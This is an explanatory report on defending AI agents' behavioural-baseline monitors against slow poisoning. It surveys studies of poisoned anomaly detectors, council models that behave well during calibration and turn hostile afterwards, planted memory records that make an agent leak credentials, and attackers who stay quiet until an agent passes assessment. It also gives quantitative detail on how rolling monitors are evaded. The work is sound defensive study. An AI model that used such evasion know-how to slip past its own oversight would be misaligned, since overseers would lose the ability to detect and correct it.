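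None of the ten attacks could evade detection at full size. After Kravchik and Shabtai made the false readings smaller, four attacks evaded detection, but one of those had been below the alarm threshold before any poisoning. Halving the threshold stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the laws of physics protect these detectors by making water levels, flows and valve positions depend on one another, so it is hard to teach the network one false relationship without spoiling its predictions for normal data.

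A larger follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), largely reversed this finding. It repeated seven of the ten attacks with detectors that examined 2 to 30 consecutive readings at a time. The 2022 columns show how many poisoned stretches of data the simpler of two attack methods needed.

| Falsified water level | 2020 result | 2022, 2 readings | 2022, 30 readings |
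|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 3, slow rise | Failed | 1 | 8 |
| Attack 7, far too high | Failed | 1 | 15 |
| Attack 16, slow fall | Worked at reduced size | 3 | Failed |
| Attack 31, too low | Reduced size needed no poisoning | 11 | 39 |
| Attack 32, far too high | Failed | 1 | 5 |
| Attack 33, too high | Worked at reduced size | 2 | 19 |
| Attack 36, far too low | Worked at reduced size | 1 | 32 |

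Across all the settings, this method succeeded in 25 of 28 tests on the seven attacks. At least one of the two methods also succeeded in every test on data from two water-distribution systems, one of them simulated. Extra sensors were no longer a reliable defence. Modelling four sensors had prevented poisoning for attack 33 in 2020, but the attack succeeded against the 2022 detector, which modelled the same four.

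Part of the reversal probably comes from how the two studies produced their attacks. The 2020 study used recorded attacks, some of them far outside the normal range. In one, a sensor reading reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. The 2022 study created its attacks by altering normal data, and none changed a reading by more than the width of the normal range. In both studies' tests on artificial signals, false values were easier to hide within the normal range than beyond it. This doesn't explain every difference, but it is a good reason not to treat either study's success rate as typical.

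Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant. Poisoning was harder there because the plant's controllers responded to the false sensor readings, which changed other measurements and could shut the plant down too early. The attacker needed one model to predict these reactions and another to predict shutdowns. With both, all four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned stretches. Without poisoning, the attacks had triggered between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three triggered none, and the fourth triggered alerts only shortly before the plant shut down, too late to help the operators.

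The 2022 study tested three ways to make poisoning harder. Lowering the alarm threshold helped. Examining longer runs of readings also helped, but slightly reduced the detector's ordinary accuracy. The third defence ran two detectors side by side, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22. On artificial signals, poisoning one detector took 8 stretches of data and poisoning the other took 5, but poisoning both together took 62. For a smaller attack, the numbers were 5, 3 and 12. The second detector delayed the attack each time but never prevented it.

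Making the poisoning take longer helps defenders, because ordinary changes in a plant can undo it and operators have more time to notice something odd. With unlimited time, Kravchik and colleagues could make the detector accept almost any attack on their artificial signals.

### Attacks on drift detection and retraining

An attacker can also target the decision to retrain. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, consider attackers who feed false data to drift detectors such as ADWIN and Page–Hinkley. The false data can be scattered observations or a whole invented pattern of behaviour. It may cause a system to adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to a real one. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot tell changes introduced by an attacker from genuine ones.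 If the invoice agent's software recalibrated after every drift alarm, an attacker could set off an alarm to get a new baseline.

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a trainable drift detector based on a small neural network and report that it withstands poisoning well. They developed it for classification and tested it on data with full or partial labels. An invoice team has few labels because most tasks that raise no alarm go unchecked. Without labels, the limits that Atarmla and Balachandran proved still apply.

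Rivas and Piplai (2026) studied attackers who try to keep a detector permanently out of date, in the AAAI symposium paper *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The detector classified network packets as harmless or malicious. Several attacking programs learned to alter malicious packets and were rewarded for finding different methods from one another. After every attack, a defending program chose one of four ways to retrain the detector, including asking human analysts for labels.

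The attacks reduced the detector's accuracy to 35% on average. Retraining usually restored most of it, until the next attack. Rivas and Piplai attribute the repeated falls to the variety of the attacks, but their second experiment casts some doubt on this. In that experiment, each attacker had three rounds in a row before the next one took over:

| Round | Accuracy after attack, new attacker each round | Accuracy after attack, same attacker each round |
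|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 35% | 32% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |

The first attacker did as much damage alone as three different attackers did in turn. A single attacker that adapts may therefore be enough.

These results are little help in understanding slow attacks on a behavioural baseline. Rivas and Piplai treat gradual change as the easier case because their classifier learns from examples labelled as malicious. If an attacker changes methods slowly, analysts can label the new packets and the classifier can learn from them in time. The invoice agent's baseline has no such labels, so gradual change is the harder case for it.

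### Hostile members of a language-model council

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, October 2026) examines a council of three language models that discuss a question before software combines their views into an answer. The software estimates each member's reliability from a calibration window of questions with known answers, and about 25 are enough. If a member is wrong more often than right, its support for an answer counts against that answer.

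This method fails if members behave well throughout the window and turn hostile afterwards. Stan and Napoletano made two of the three members hostile and varied how much of the window they were hostile for. When both turned hostile only after the window, the combined answers were right 17% of the time, compared with 37% for a simple majority vote.

Stan and Napoletano then checked whether the change was visible in the fitted model. For each member and each correct answer, the software estimates how often they support each possible answer. The drift score is the average total variation (1 minus the overlap between two distributions) between these estimates and those from a clean window. Two clean windows differ by about 0.033 by chance alone, which is the noise floor.

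When a tenth of the window was contaminated, drift was 0.036, too close to the noise floor to notice. It rose to 0.074, more than twice the noise floor, when a fifth was contaminated. If the invoice agent's monitor were similarly sensitive, it could miss three days of changed behaviour in a 30-day window. The exact number of days would depend on the measurement and the amount of data, and it might differ for gradual change, because the council members changed abruptly.

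Contamination affects the council in the opposite way to an unlabelled baseline, because the calibration questions have known answers and hostile behaviour in the window therefore exposes the members responsible. One version of the method was right 45% of the time when a fifth of the window was contaminated and 72% of the time when all of it was. The comparison with a clean window, which serves as a fixed reference, is the part that applies to agents.

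In the council experiments, one hostile member out of three corrupted between 44% and 59% of the evidence, more than the expected share of about 33%, because it persuaded honest members to change their answers. The earlier calculation for 50 invoice agents assumed that taking over one gave an attacker 2% of the pooled data. The attacker's share, ν, could be considerably higher if the agents read one another's messages or share notes.

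### Harmful records in an agent's memory

Many agents store notes from earlier tasks and retrieve a few of them before each action. An attacker who plants a harmful note can change the agent's behaviour long after the original message has gone. Pan, Chen and colleagues call this "memory drift" in *DriftGuard* (November 2026), although a single note can cause it and the change need not be gradual.

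In one example of the problem, an agent that books flights retrieves five stored records. One harmless record looks suspicious because its wording is unusual and the agent attends to it heavily. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses that address, leaks the customer's credentials and reports a successful booking. A filter that judged the records by their text would probably remove the harmless record instead of the malicious one.

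DriftGuard identifies the harmful record by experiment:

1. Save the agent's state just before an action and let it continue normally.
2. Return to the same state, remove the suspicious instructions from one record and let the agent continue again.
3. Check whether the next action changed, the attack disappeared, a rule violation disappeared or the agent now completed its task.
4. Do the same for every other record, and repeat the comparisons to reduce the effect of random variation.

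Five records require five extra runs, which is too slow for a working agent. DriftGuard therefore does these runs in advance and trains a model on the results to estimate each record's risk before the agent acts. Pan and colleagues report that the model identifies harmful records accurately without extra runs while the agent is working.

A planted record doesn't need to shift the baseline slowly. If the agent retrieves it on many tasks, the alarm rate may jump, but only until the new behaviour fills the rolling window. If it retrieves the record on only a few, the alarm rate may hardly change.

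Replaying stored invoices, as described earlier, can help here. If the results differ and the log shows no approved change, the agent's memory may also be the cause. The team can check by rerunning the same invoices with individual memory records removed. The replay works only if the agent's current memory is loaded. With an empty memory, the agent would probably behave normally, and the team might wrongly blame the new invoices.

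### What is different about an agent's baseline

None of these studies tests slow poisoning of a production AI agent's behavioural baseline. ConfGuard's tests with covert attackers involve maintenance agents (see the next section). For most other agents, readers have to judge how far results from older detectors apply.

The protection that Kravchik and Shabtai found in 2020 will probably be weaker for agents. Their attacker falsified one sensor while the others stayed accurate, so the readings contradicted one another. An agent's log, however, usually records what the agent really did. If planted text makes the invoice agent read twice as many records, its token use and cost will also rise, just as they would for a complicated but legitimate invoice, so adding those measurements gives the monitor little new evidence. Checking whether the records belong to the customer named on the invoice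 would be more useful, because legitimate growth shouldn't change that.

The attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for an autoencoder and used it on a different type of neural network, the attack failed in all 70 settings they tried. The poison reduced the second network's error on the attack by about as much as it had reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to avoid an alarm. A rolling 99th percentile is much easier to guess than a neural network's weights, so keeping the detector secret would protect an invoice team less.

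Someone who sends invoices would still find it hard to keep every task just below the threshold, because they can't see the record counts and the agent's behaviour varies between runs. The chemical plant's reactions made poisoning harder in a similar way.

Agents also change more often than water-treatment plants. A new model may respond differently to the attacker's text and undo months of gradual poisoning. But the team will also collect a new baseline for that model. If the attacker's text still works, the new baseline will include the text's effects from the first day, and the attacker won't need to move slowly.

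## Limiting how far the baseline can be shifted

A gradual attack works when each new baseline starts from the previous one. To stop it, the team needs a reference point that the attacker's recent data cannot change, such as an old record, another agent or a fixed rule. All of these make legitimate changes take more work to accept and still miss some attacks.

### A second, slower baseline

AEBA, Sharif's draft specification, which includes protocols for exchanging baselines, also addresses baseline poisoning. It requires each agent to have a rolling baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a long-term reference baseline, with a recommended window of 90 days. Software scores new behaviour against both, and a significant divergence between the two baselines is a reason to raise an alarm.

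AEBA is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's tracker lists Sharif's April 2026 version as an individual document with no route to publication assigned. A second version, dated 26 August 2026, expires on 27 February 2027 and has the same baseline rules as the first. Neither version reports any tests, gives a number for "significant" divergence or specifies whether the 90-day reference moves forward as new data arrives.

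If the reference does move forward, a slow attack can shift both baselines. Suppose an attacker raises the invoice agent's record count by 0.13% a day. On average, data in a 24-hour window is half a day old and data in a 90-day window is 45 days old. Once the rise has filled both windows, the gap between their medians is

44.5 × 0.13% ≈ 6%

The daily median has a standard error of about 2%, so the gap is about three standard errors. A single-day test that requires three standard errors would miss it about half the time. Meanwhile, the median doubles in about 17 months.

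If the data were as tidy as in this example, repeating the test every day would catch the rise soon after the gap reached 6%. But real daily counts also vary with who sends invoices, and legitimate growth creates the same gap. A team might therefore have to tolerate a gap of 10%, which would let an attacker raise the count by about 0.2% a day and double it in less than a year. The gap stops growing after 90 days, however long the attack continues, so comparing two moving baselines limits how fast an attacker can shift them but not how far.

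With a 180-day window instead of a 90-day one, the attacker can move only about half as fast and stay within the same gap, but legitimate changes also cause alarms for longer. After the merger, the 24-hour and 90-day medians would differ by more than 10% for about ten weeks, and a 180-day window would double that time. The team could replace the slow baseline by hand, but it would first have to decide that the change was legitimate.

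### An approved snapshot with a cap on automatic change

A fixed reference does not have this weakness. It also needed much less computation than a moving reference in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which implements both to test for drift in e-commerce data.

For the invoice agent, the fixed reference can be an approved snapshot, with a cap on how far automatic updates may move the threshold from the snapshot's value. If that value is 64 records and the cap is 15%, automatic updates can raise the threshold to about 74 at most. Even an attacker who controls every task and has unlimited time would need a person's approval to raise it further.

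Legitimate growth also reaches the cap. At 1% a day, this takes

ln(1.15) / ln(1.01) ≈ 14 days

so someone has to review the baseline every two weeks.

| Cap | Highest automatic threshold | Days between reviews, growth of 0.1% a day | Days between reviews, growth of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67 records | 49 | 5 |
| 15% | 74 records | 140 | 14 |
| 30% | 83 records | 262 | 26 |

Random variation can also trigger a very narrow cap. A threshold estimated from one day of tasks can easily be 12% too high or too low, so a 5% cap makes sense only with a much longer window. After the merger, the correct threshold is 96, but the cap would hold it at 74, and the monitor would raise about 36 alarms a day until someone approved a new snapshot.

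The software has to measure the 15% from the snapshot. If it measured from the previous threshold, the increases would compound like the safety margin described earlier. They would also compound if reviewers approved every proposal. At growth of 1% a day, reviewers would see about 26 proposals a year and could easily start approving them without much thought.

An agent that reaches the cap can keep running while a person reviews it. *Recursive Governance* recommends a two-stage response when an agent departs from its registered task. First, a person compares a random sample of the agent's recent written reasoning with that task. The organisation takes the agent offline only if the departure is very large or persists, and then validates it fully before letting it return. Most false alarms therefore don't interrupt the agent's work, although an attacker's data could continue to accumulate during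 the first stage.

### ConfGuard's tests of rolling and verified references

*ConfGuard* has the most relevant measurements of how an attacker can move a monitor's reference. It protects language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance. A separate model uses sensor readings to predict an engine's remaining life in cycles (periods of operation, such as flights). An attacker who slightly falsifies these readings can change the prediction and cause the agent to order needless maintenance or miss an approaching failure.

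The monitor compares each prediction with an admitted history, which contains the last k predictions it accepted for that engine. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If the monitor accepted a prediction of 80 cycles ten cycles ago, the current prediction should be about 70. The monitor makes this adjustment for every prediction in the history and takes the median. If the new prediction is too far from that median, the monitor sends the case to a person and leaves the prediction out of the history.

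Leaving rejected predictions out of the monitor's history makes the false-alarm rate hard to control. When the monitor wrongly rejects a prediction, its history becomes slightly out of date, so the next prediction is more likely to look wrong too. Consecutive sensor windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles. A threshold set by ranking individual windows doesn't account for either problem. With such a threshold, the monitor escalated 14% of clean windows on simulated jet engines, using a history of five predictions and a target of 5%.

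*ConfGuard* therefore calibrates over whole trajectories, each of which is the full sequence of windows from one engine. It runs the complete monitor on m clean trajectories, multiplies the original thresholds by a factor λ, and records the share of windows escalated in each trajectory, L. It then chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_m + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%

Escalating more windows can occasionally lower L later in a trajectory, so the calculation uses the highest L at that λ or any larger one. With this method, the monitor escalated 3.4% of clean windows, within the 5% target. The guarantee applies to the average across engines, so an individual engine can still exceed 5%.

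Even if every L is zero, the formula requires at least 19 trajectories for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. A company with 50 similar invoice agents could treat each agent's clean history as one trajectory and aim for 5%, but a company with a single agent could not use this method.

The next table shows how often an attacker who knew the thresholds could cause needless maintenance without triggering the monitor. All figures are for 100 simulated test engines and a 5% escalation target. The one-attempt attacker faces a clean history, while the persistent attacker starts when the engine begins to degrade and adjusts every later window.

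| Attacker | Reference | Share of healthy windows where the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Fixed physical range | 52.9% |
| One attempt | Last 30 admitted predictions | 4.6% |
| Persistent | Fixed physical range | 100% |
| Persistent | Last 5 admitted predictions | 86.8% |
| Persistent | Last 30 admitted predictions | 63.8% |
| Persistent | Reference renewed at an inspection every 25 cycles | 48.0% |
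| Persistent | Reference renewed at an inspection every 50 cycles | 65.5% |

The admitted history works well against a single attempt but is much weaker against a persistent attacker, because each accepted prediction enters the history and moves the range for the next one. The monitor with a history of 30 predictions did not catch the persistent attacker before harm on any engine. Making the monitor more sensitive helped little. With a history of five, raising the escalation target from 5% to 20% lowered the persistent attacker's success from 86.8% to 77.5%, but the monitor escalated more than five times as many clean windows. These persistent attacks are idealised, so the attack figures are upper bounds.

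*ConfGuard* proposes tying the reference to the last state a person verified. The results for renewal every 25 cycles partly support this. At 50 cycles, the reference was too old to track the engine, the range of acceptable predictions widened, and the attacker did slightly better than against the rolling history. An approved snapshot for the invoice agent could go stale in the same way if the company's business changed quickly. Renewing it more often would help, provided the reviewer had evidence the attacker could not influence.

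An attacker can also try to overload the human reviewers. When the attacker in *ConfGuard* tried to cause as many escalations as possible, the monitor sent 96.1% of queries to people. Someone who can repeatedly push the invoice agent over its cap could also keep its reviewers busy, though this would be easy to notice.

### Monitoring against a registered rate

Approving a snapshot does not make later behaviour safe. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies attackers who behave normally until an agent passes its assessment, then become active. In one experiment with banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, all 48 assessments ended in approval. Once the attacker became active, there were 96 security violations in 192 tasks, compared with none in the 191 tasks with a usable result from matched runs without an active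 attacker.

Singh therefore proposes continued monitoring against a registered reference, here a maximum acceptable event rate, p₀, set before deployment and never updated from new data. The monitor uses a bankroll like the one in the section on detecting change. It divides the initial stake among bets on many rates above p₀. For a bet on rate r, each event multiplies that bet's stake by r/p₀, and each task without an event multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀). If the total reaches 1/α, the monitor permanently stops the agent. As long as the true rate stays at or below p₀, the chance of a wrongful stop is at most α.

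Let H be the planned number of tasks, which must be at least 8. Whatever the attacker does, the number of events above p₀ per task is at most

√( ½H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)) ) + 1

This limit grows roughly with the square root of H, so the excess per task shrinks over a long deployment. An attacker can keep raising a rolling baseline, so a rolling baseline has no such limit.

For the invoice agent, let an event be a task that reads more than 64 records, with p₀ and α both at 1%. The formula allows about 770 events above the expected 300 over a month of 30,000 tasks, and about 2,800 above the expected 3,650 over a year of 365,000 tasks. These are worst-case limits, and they are loose when the event is rare. The formula limits only the number of tasks that exceed 64 records, so an attacker could read far more than 64 records in each permitted task.

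Singh tested the monitor in 48 deployments of 24 banking tasks each, against an attacker who knew its rule and could see the current bankroll. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 agents, and average violations per deployment fell 68%, from 12.00 to 3.81. Violations per completed task fell less, by about 38%, from 0.50 to about 0.31, because the average number of completed tasks also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21. In 48 deployments without an active attacker, the monitor raised no alarms.

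The protection depends on setting the reference rate close to the true rate. If the company registers p₀ as 2% when the true rate is 1%, an attacker can add about ten events a day without exceeding the registered rate. The monitor also has to observe each event reliably. AgentDojo can check whether an agent violated a security goal, but an invoice company will often have no such check. The company can count large reads, but that count also rises after a merger, and someone would then have to register a new rate.

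### Comparing an agent with its peers

A peer group is a set of agents with the same role, such as 50 invoice agents that handle similar customers. The team can divide each agent's daily median by the median across the group. If every agent's record count rises by 20% at the end of the quarter, the ratios stay the same. If an attacker raises one agent's count by 0.13% a day, that agent's ratio rises by about 12% in 90 days and about 60% in a year. Unlike the gap between two rolling baselines, the ratio keeps growing. The team has to compare it with a stored ratio, because a rolling average of the ratio would also adapt to the attack.

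This comparison works only if the agents are similar. If a company buys a competitor in one region, the workload of three agents may change while that of the other 47 stays the same, which would look like an attack on those three. Splitting the group by region would help, but an attacker could dominate the smaller groups more easily.

An attacker could also try to change who counts as a peer. Sharif's draft requires a recognised authority to sign a list of each group's members, along with the group's purpose and the dates for which the list is valid. This stops an agent from joining a group with a more permissive baseline, and makes it harder for someone to create dozens of fake agents that support one another.

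Peer comparison can miss a change that affects every agent, such as a new shared model. If a new model makes every invoice agent read 40% more records, each agent's ratio to the group median stays the same and no alarm is raised. This avoids a false alarm if the extra reading is harmless, but the ratios would also stay the same if the new model made every agent more willing to follow instructions planted in invoices. A poisoned tool description or a shared document can also affect every agent at once. If a problem affects 30 of 50 agents, the group median shifts towards them and the 20 unaffected agents look abnormal.

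The team can introduce updates gradually so that some peers remain useful for comparison. If five agents receive a new model a week before the rest, the team can use the other 45 to see what would have happened without it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends testing updates before adopting them. An organisation defines which failures it will not accept, groups test cases by risk and runs each case several times. If any group's results are worse than the limit set for that group, someone reviews the update before it goes into use. Neither method helps when a provider changes a model for everyone without notice, so the team still needs a fixed reference.

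The following times ignore random variation and assume that the team raises an alarm when the two rolling baselines differ by 10% or an agent's ratio to its peers rises by 10%. The cap allows a 15% change from the snapshot, with weekly updates.

| Attack | 24-hour and 90-day baselines | Cap on automatic change | Peer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a week, one agent | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
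| 0.05% a day, one agent | Never | 9 months | 6 months |
| 0.05% a day, all 50 agents | Never | 9 months | Never |

### Medians and trimmed means

Robust estimators reduce the influence of extreme data without needing a separate reference. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted data. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share, such as 10%, at each end and averages the rest. This table shows both, calculated on the logarithms of the invoice agent's record counts and converted back into records.

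| Estimator | Standard error with 1,000 tasks | Highest value if the attacker controls 5% of tasks | Attacker's share that removes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6% | No limit | Any |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 1.6% | 20.9 records | 10% |
| Median | 2.0% | 20.7 records | 50% |

The trimmed mean is almost as precise as the ordinary mean here and protects well against a single supplier. The median is a little noisier but withstands a much larger attack.

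With either of them, the 99th percentile still fails once the attacker controls more than 1% of the data. The team could instead set the threshold at 3.2 times the median, the ratio in its approved snapshot. An attacker with 5% of the tasks could then raise the threshold only from 64 records to about 66. But a fixed ratio doesn't adapt when legitimate tasks become more varied. If the standard deviation of the logarithms rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the median stayed the same, the monitor would raise 26 alarms a day instead of 10.

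More complicated detectors have robust versions too. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes robust forms of principal component analysis and support vector machines (which can learn a boundary around normal data) that tolerate arbitrarily corrupted training examples. Rubinstein and colleagues also used a robust detector in their defence for internet traffic.

All these methods assume that most of the data is sound, so they fail if an attacker takes over the agent. For the same reason, the median in *ConfGuard*'s admitted history resists a single corrupted prediction but not a persistent attacker, who eventually supplies the whole history. Robust estimators are therefore most useful against outsiders who control a small share of the tasks.

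### Signed records of legitimate changes

A record of approved changes can show why a baseline moved. Sharif's draft requires the software that runs an agent to sign a record whenever someone deploys code, updates a dependency or changes the model version. If the agent's behaviour shifts abruptly without such a record beforehand, the monitor raises an alarm. Each record contains a sequence number and a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting a record leaves a visible gap.

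A signature proves which key signed the record, but not that the change was safe. The record could also state how much the change should affect each measurement, which would make it harder to hide an attack behind a genuine update. If tests show that a new prompt increases record counts by 20%, the team could accept an increase of that size automatically and review anything larger. However, this would require testing every change, and the prediction might be wrong for harmless reasons.

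Changes that involve no deployment leave no such record. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes an agent that learns from user ratings. An attacker uses many hijacked computers to give five stars whenever the agent recommends a fraudulent provider and one star whenever it recommends an honest one. The agent's preferences gradually change without any deployment. The paper recommends also monitoring the ratings for signs such as a sudden surge from one region or submissions at suspiciously regular intervals.

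### Limits that no baseline can relax

An absolute limit does not depend on past behaviour, so an attacker cannot raise it by changing the data. One example is the ban suggested earlier on reading more than 200 records in one task. Legitimate tasks would exceed this limit about once in 16 months before the merger and about once every two weeks after it, so the company would then need a way for a person to approve exceptions.

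A per-task limit can still allow much harm in total. An attacker who kept every task just below 200 records could read almost 200,000 a day, compared with the usual 23,000 or so. A second limit of 40,000 records a day would prevent this and still leave room for the 34,000 that the agent reads after the merger. Neither the agent nor the recalibration software should have permission to change these limits.

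Limits on what an agent may do can be stricter than limits on how much it may do. The company could allow the agent to read records only for the customer named on the invoice and pay only approved bank accounts. *ConfGuard* has a similar fixed check. It works out how urgent maintenance should be from the equipment's predicted remaining life and rejects any order with a different urgency. Planted text succeeded in changing the urgency 29% of the time with a defensive prompt alone, but never with this check and the sensor monitor in place. The paper points out that the zero success rate follows from how the check defines success.

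The check barely protected the other fields in the order. Attacks on part numbers, technicians and scheduling succeeded 16% of the time with the check and 18% without it. Adding a monitor that tracked whether these values came from retrieved text stopped all of these attacks, but sent 24% of those attacked cases to a person.

Sharif acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect an agent whose behaviour is malicious but always within its baseline. For example, if an invoice agent had emailed customer files to a stranger since its first day, comparing its behaviour with its own past would not reveal the problem. A rule restricting who may receive customer data would stop the first email, but someone has to anticipate the harm to write such a rule.

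## Testing the monitoring and recovering from a shifted baseline

A team can test its monitor by adding a slow change of known size and start date to old logs, then replaying them through the monitor. The test has to include recalibration, because slow attackers exploit it. If a real attack has already shifted the baseline, the team needs the same logs to work out when the shift began and which baseline to restore.

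### Replaying old logs

A simpler test that scores individual events against a frozen baseline can give badly wrong results. On day 90 of the earlier 1%-a-day rise, it would report 296 alarms, while the real system's rolling threshold would produce only 20. It can also miss false alarms, such as those that build up when the software leaves flagged tasks out of each new baseline.

*Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that the benchmarks it reviews use batch evaluation, although a live monitor has to assess each observation as it arrives. Several recent accuracy measures, including VUS, are also designed to ignore detection delay. The Numenta benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015), tests detectors that learn as they run, and it rewards early detection. It also rewards automatic adaptation to new behaviour, which is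 a doubtful goal for a security monitor unless the test data includes slow attacks. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found the most common benchmarks unsuitable even for comparing algorithms, so a team's own logs are a better starting point.

A replay test can go as follows:

1. Take several months of logs and choose all the monitor's settings using only the earlier part.
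2. Feed the later part through the monitor in its original order, with the original times. Include the admission rules, recalibrations, caps and approvals.
3. Count the alarms with nothing added.
4. Add a gradual change from a chosen day, such as 1% more records per day, and run the whole period again.
5. Repeat with other speeds, start dates and shares of affected tasks.

To simulate approvals, the tester has to decide how the reviewer behaves. The most pessimistic assumption is that the reviewer approves every proposal, and this may also be the most realistic after a few months of routine proposals.

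The added change should resemble what the agent would log, with token use and cost rising along with the record count. If only the record count rose, the mismatch would make the attack too easy to catch. The tester should also add a harmless change, such as the merger, to find out how many alarms reviewers would face.

Existing software can do part of this testing. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) describes a function that runs a change detector over a stored dataset. With the alarm limit set to infinity, the function never stops early and returns the detector's score at every step, so a team can compare many limits after a single run. But if alarms affect the baseline, for instance by keeping tasks out of it, each limit needs its own run.

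A replay cannot show how an attacker would respond to the monitor. An attacker who noticed that the company was holding certain invoices might slow down or stop for a month, but the change added to the replay follows a fixed schedule.

### Measuring performance

The replay should produce three figures for each setting: false alarms per agent-week, detection delay, and displacement at detection. An agent-week is one agent monitored for one week, so a team can compare results from fleets of different sizes. For a single agent, the false-alarm rate is the inverse of the average run length. Displacement shows how much the attacker gained before the alarm.

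The next table compares two ways of detecting a rise in the invoice agent's record counts. In both, the software resets the rolling threshold every day to the 99th percentile of the previous 30 days. Under the alarm-count rule, the team investigates any day with at least 20 alarms. The CUSUM compares the daily median with an approved snapshot, using the same settings as before. Displacement is the rise in the rolling threshold. The figures are approximate averages for independent tasks with no seasonal pattern.

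| Added rise | Delay, alarm count | Displacement, alarm count | Delay, CUSUM | Displacement, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a day | 3 days | 1% | 2 days | Under 1% |
| 1% a day | 11 days | 2% | 5 days | Under 1% |
| 0.1% a day | 4 months | 12% | 3 weeks | Under 1% |

A team that tested only fast changes would see little difference between the two methods. Their false-alarm rates are also similar, at about one per 43 agent-weeks for the alarm count and one per 66 for the CUSUM. But with the slowest rise, the daily count reaches 20 only about twice as often as by chance. An investigator would probably find one slightly busy day and close the case.

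Averaging detection delays over different attacks hides the differences between them. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) tested a detector of false aircraft messages. The detector took roughly 26 to 37 times as long to catch attacks that shifted the reported altitude as it took to catch the attacks it detected fastest. The paper attributes the longer delays to these attacks changing only one measurement.

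Low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to measure. If a replay of 100 agent-weeks produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 3 per 100 agent-weeks, twice the CUSUM's rate in this example. A single agent would need nearly two years to produce that many logs. Fifty agents could do it in two weeks, but those two weeks wouldn't include a quarter-end, and agents that share a model don't provide fully independent evidence.

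### When the test log already contains an attack

Suppose an attacker was already increasing the invoice agent's record counts by 0.1% a day when the company recorded its test log. The CUSUM triggers an alarm during the replay. Assuming the log is clean, the tester counts this as a false alarm and raises the limit until the alarm disappears. The team then deploys a monitor that it has tuned not to flag the ongoing attack.

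The tester should therefore investigate alarms in the unaltered log before calling them false, and separately list any that remain unexplained. Comparing the beginning and end of the log with an older approved snapshot also helps, but won't reveal an attack that began before the snapshot. To cover that case, the team can run the agent with an empty memory on invoices written by the team's own staff, and use the resulting log for some of the tests. This log is less realistic, but outsiders have had no chance to influence it.

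### How many alarms people can investigate

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one agent can overwhelm a team that monitors hundreds. Suppose a company has 500 agents with 20 measurements each, and tests every measurement once a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

500 × 20 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day

Each agent causes only about one false alarm every seven weeks.

A November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, gives some idea of the work false alarms create. IT Brew reports that it covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security, just over half said they typically needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and any repairs. If each false alarm took four staff-hours, ten a day would take 40 staff-hours. If the agents also run at weekends,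 false alarms alone would keep seven people busy full-time.

The survey asked about behavioural anomalies of all kinds, including those in people's accounts. Its four hours may also include waiting time and repairs that a false alarm doesn't need, so 40 hours could be too high. In a survey by another vendor, Trellix, 600 heads of security said that responding to an insider incident takes about eight hours, on top of seven to detect it, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). A confirmed incident should take longer than a false alarm, so this doesn't show whether 40 hours is too high. A company would do better to time its own investigations.

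Respondents to the Abnormal AI survey gave mixed answers about how well their teams can define normal behaviour for agents. The company's announcement says that 46% were not at all effective at this, while IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty with it. Yet about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. While 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation, only about half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. The exact percentages deserve little weight because respondents were judging their own organisations and Abnormal AI sells a product meant to address the problem.

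To get down to two false alarms a day, or about eight staff-hours, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate per test from 0.1% to 0.02%. At that rate, testing the invoice agent's daily median for increases would take an average of about 16 days to detect a lasting 4% rise, up from about 7. The aircraft study reduced false alarms by waiting for several suspicious results in a row, but this also delays detection. Grouping related alarms adds less delay. If an agent's token count and cost both exceed their thresholds on the same day, one person can investigate them together. Grouping also helps when a new shared model sets off alarms on hundreds of agents at once.

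### Restoring an earlier baseline

Once a team suspects that an attacker has shifted a baseline, it can recover in this order:

1. Freeze automatic updates and save copies of the logs, baselines and agent's memory. Leave the alarms on.
2. Rescore the stored history against the last approved snapshot.
3. Estimate when the change began.
4. Discard every baseline that includes data from after that date, even if a person approved it.
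5. Restore the most recent baseline that remains.
6. Review the tasks that the shifted baseline let through.

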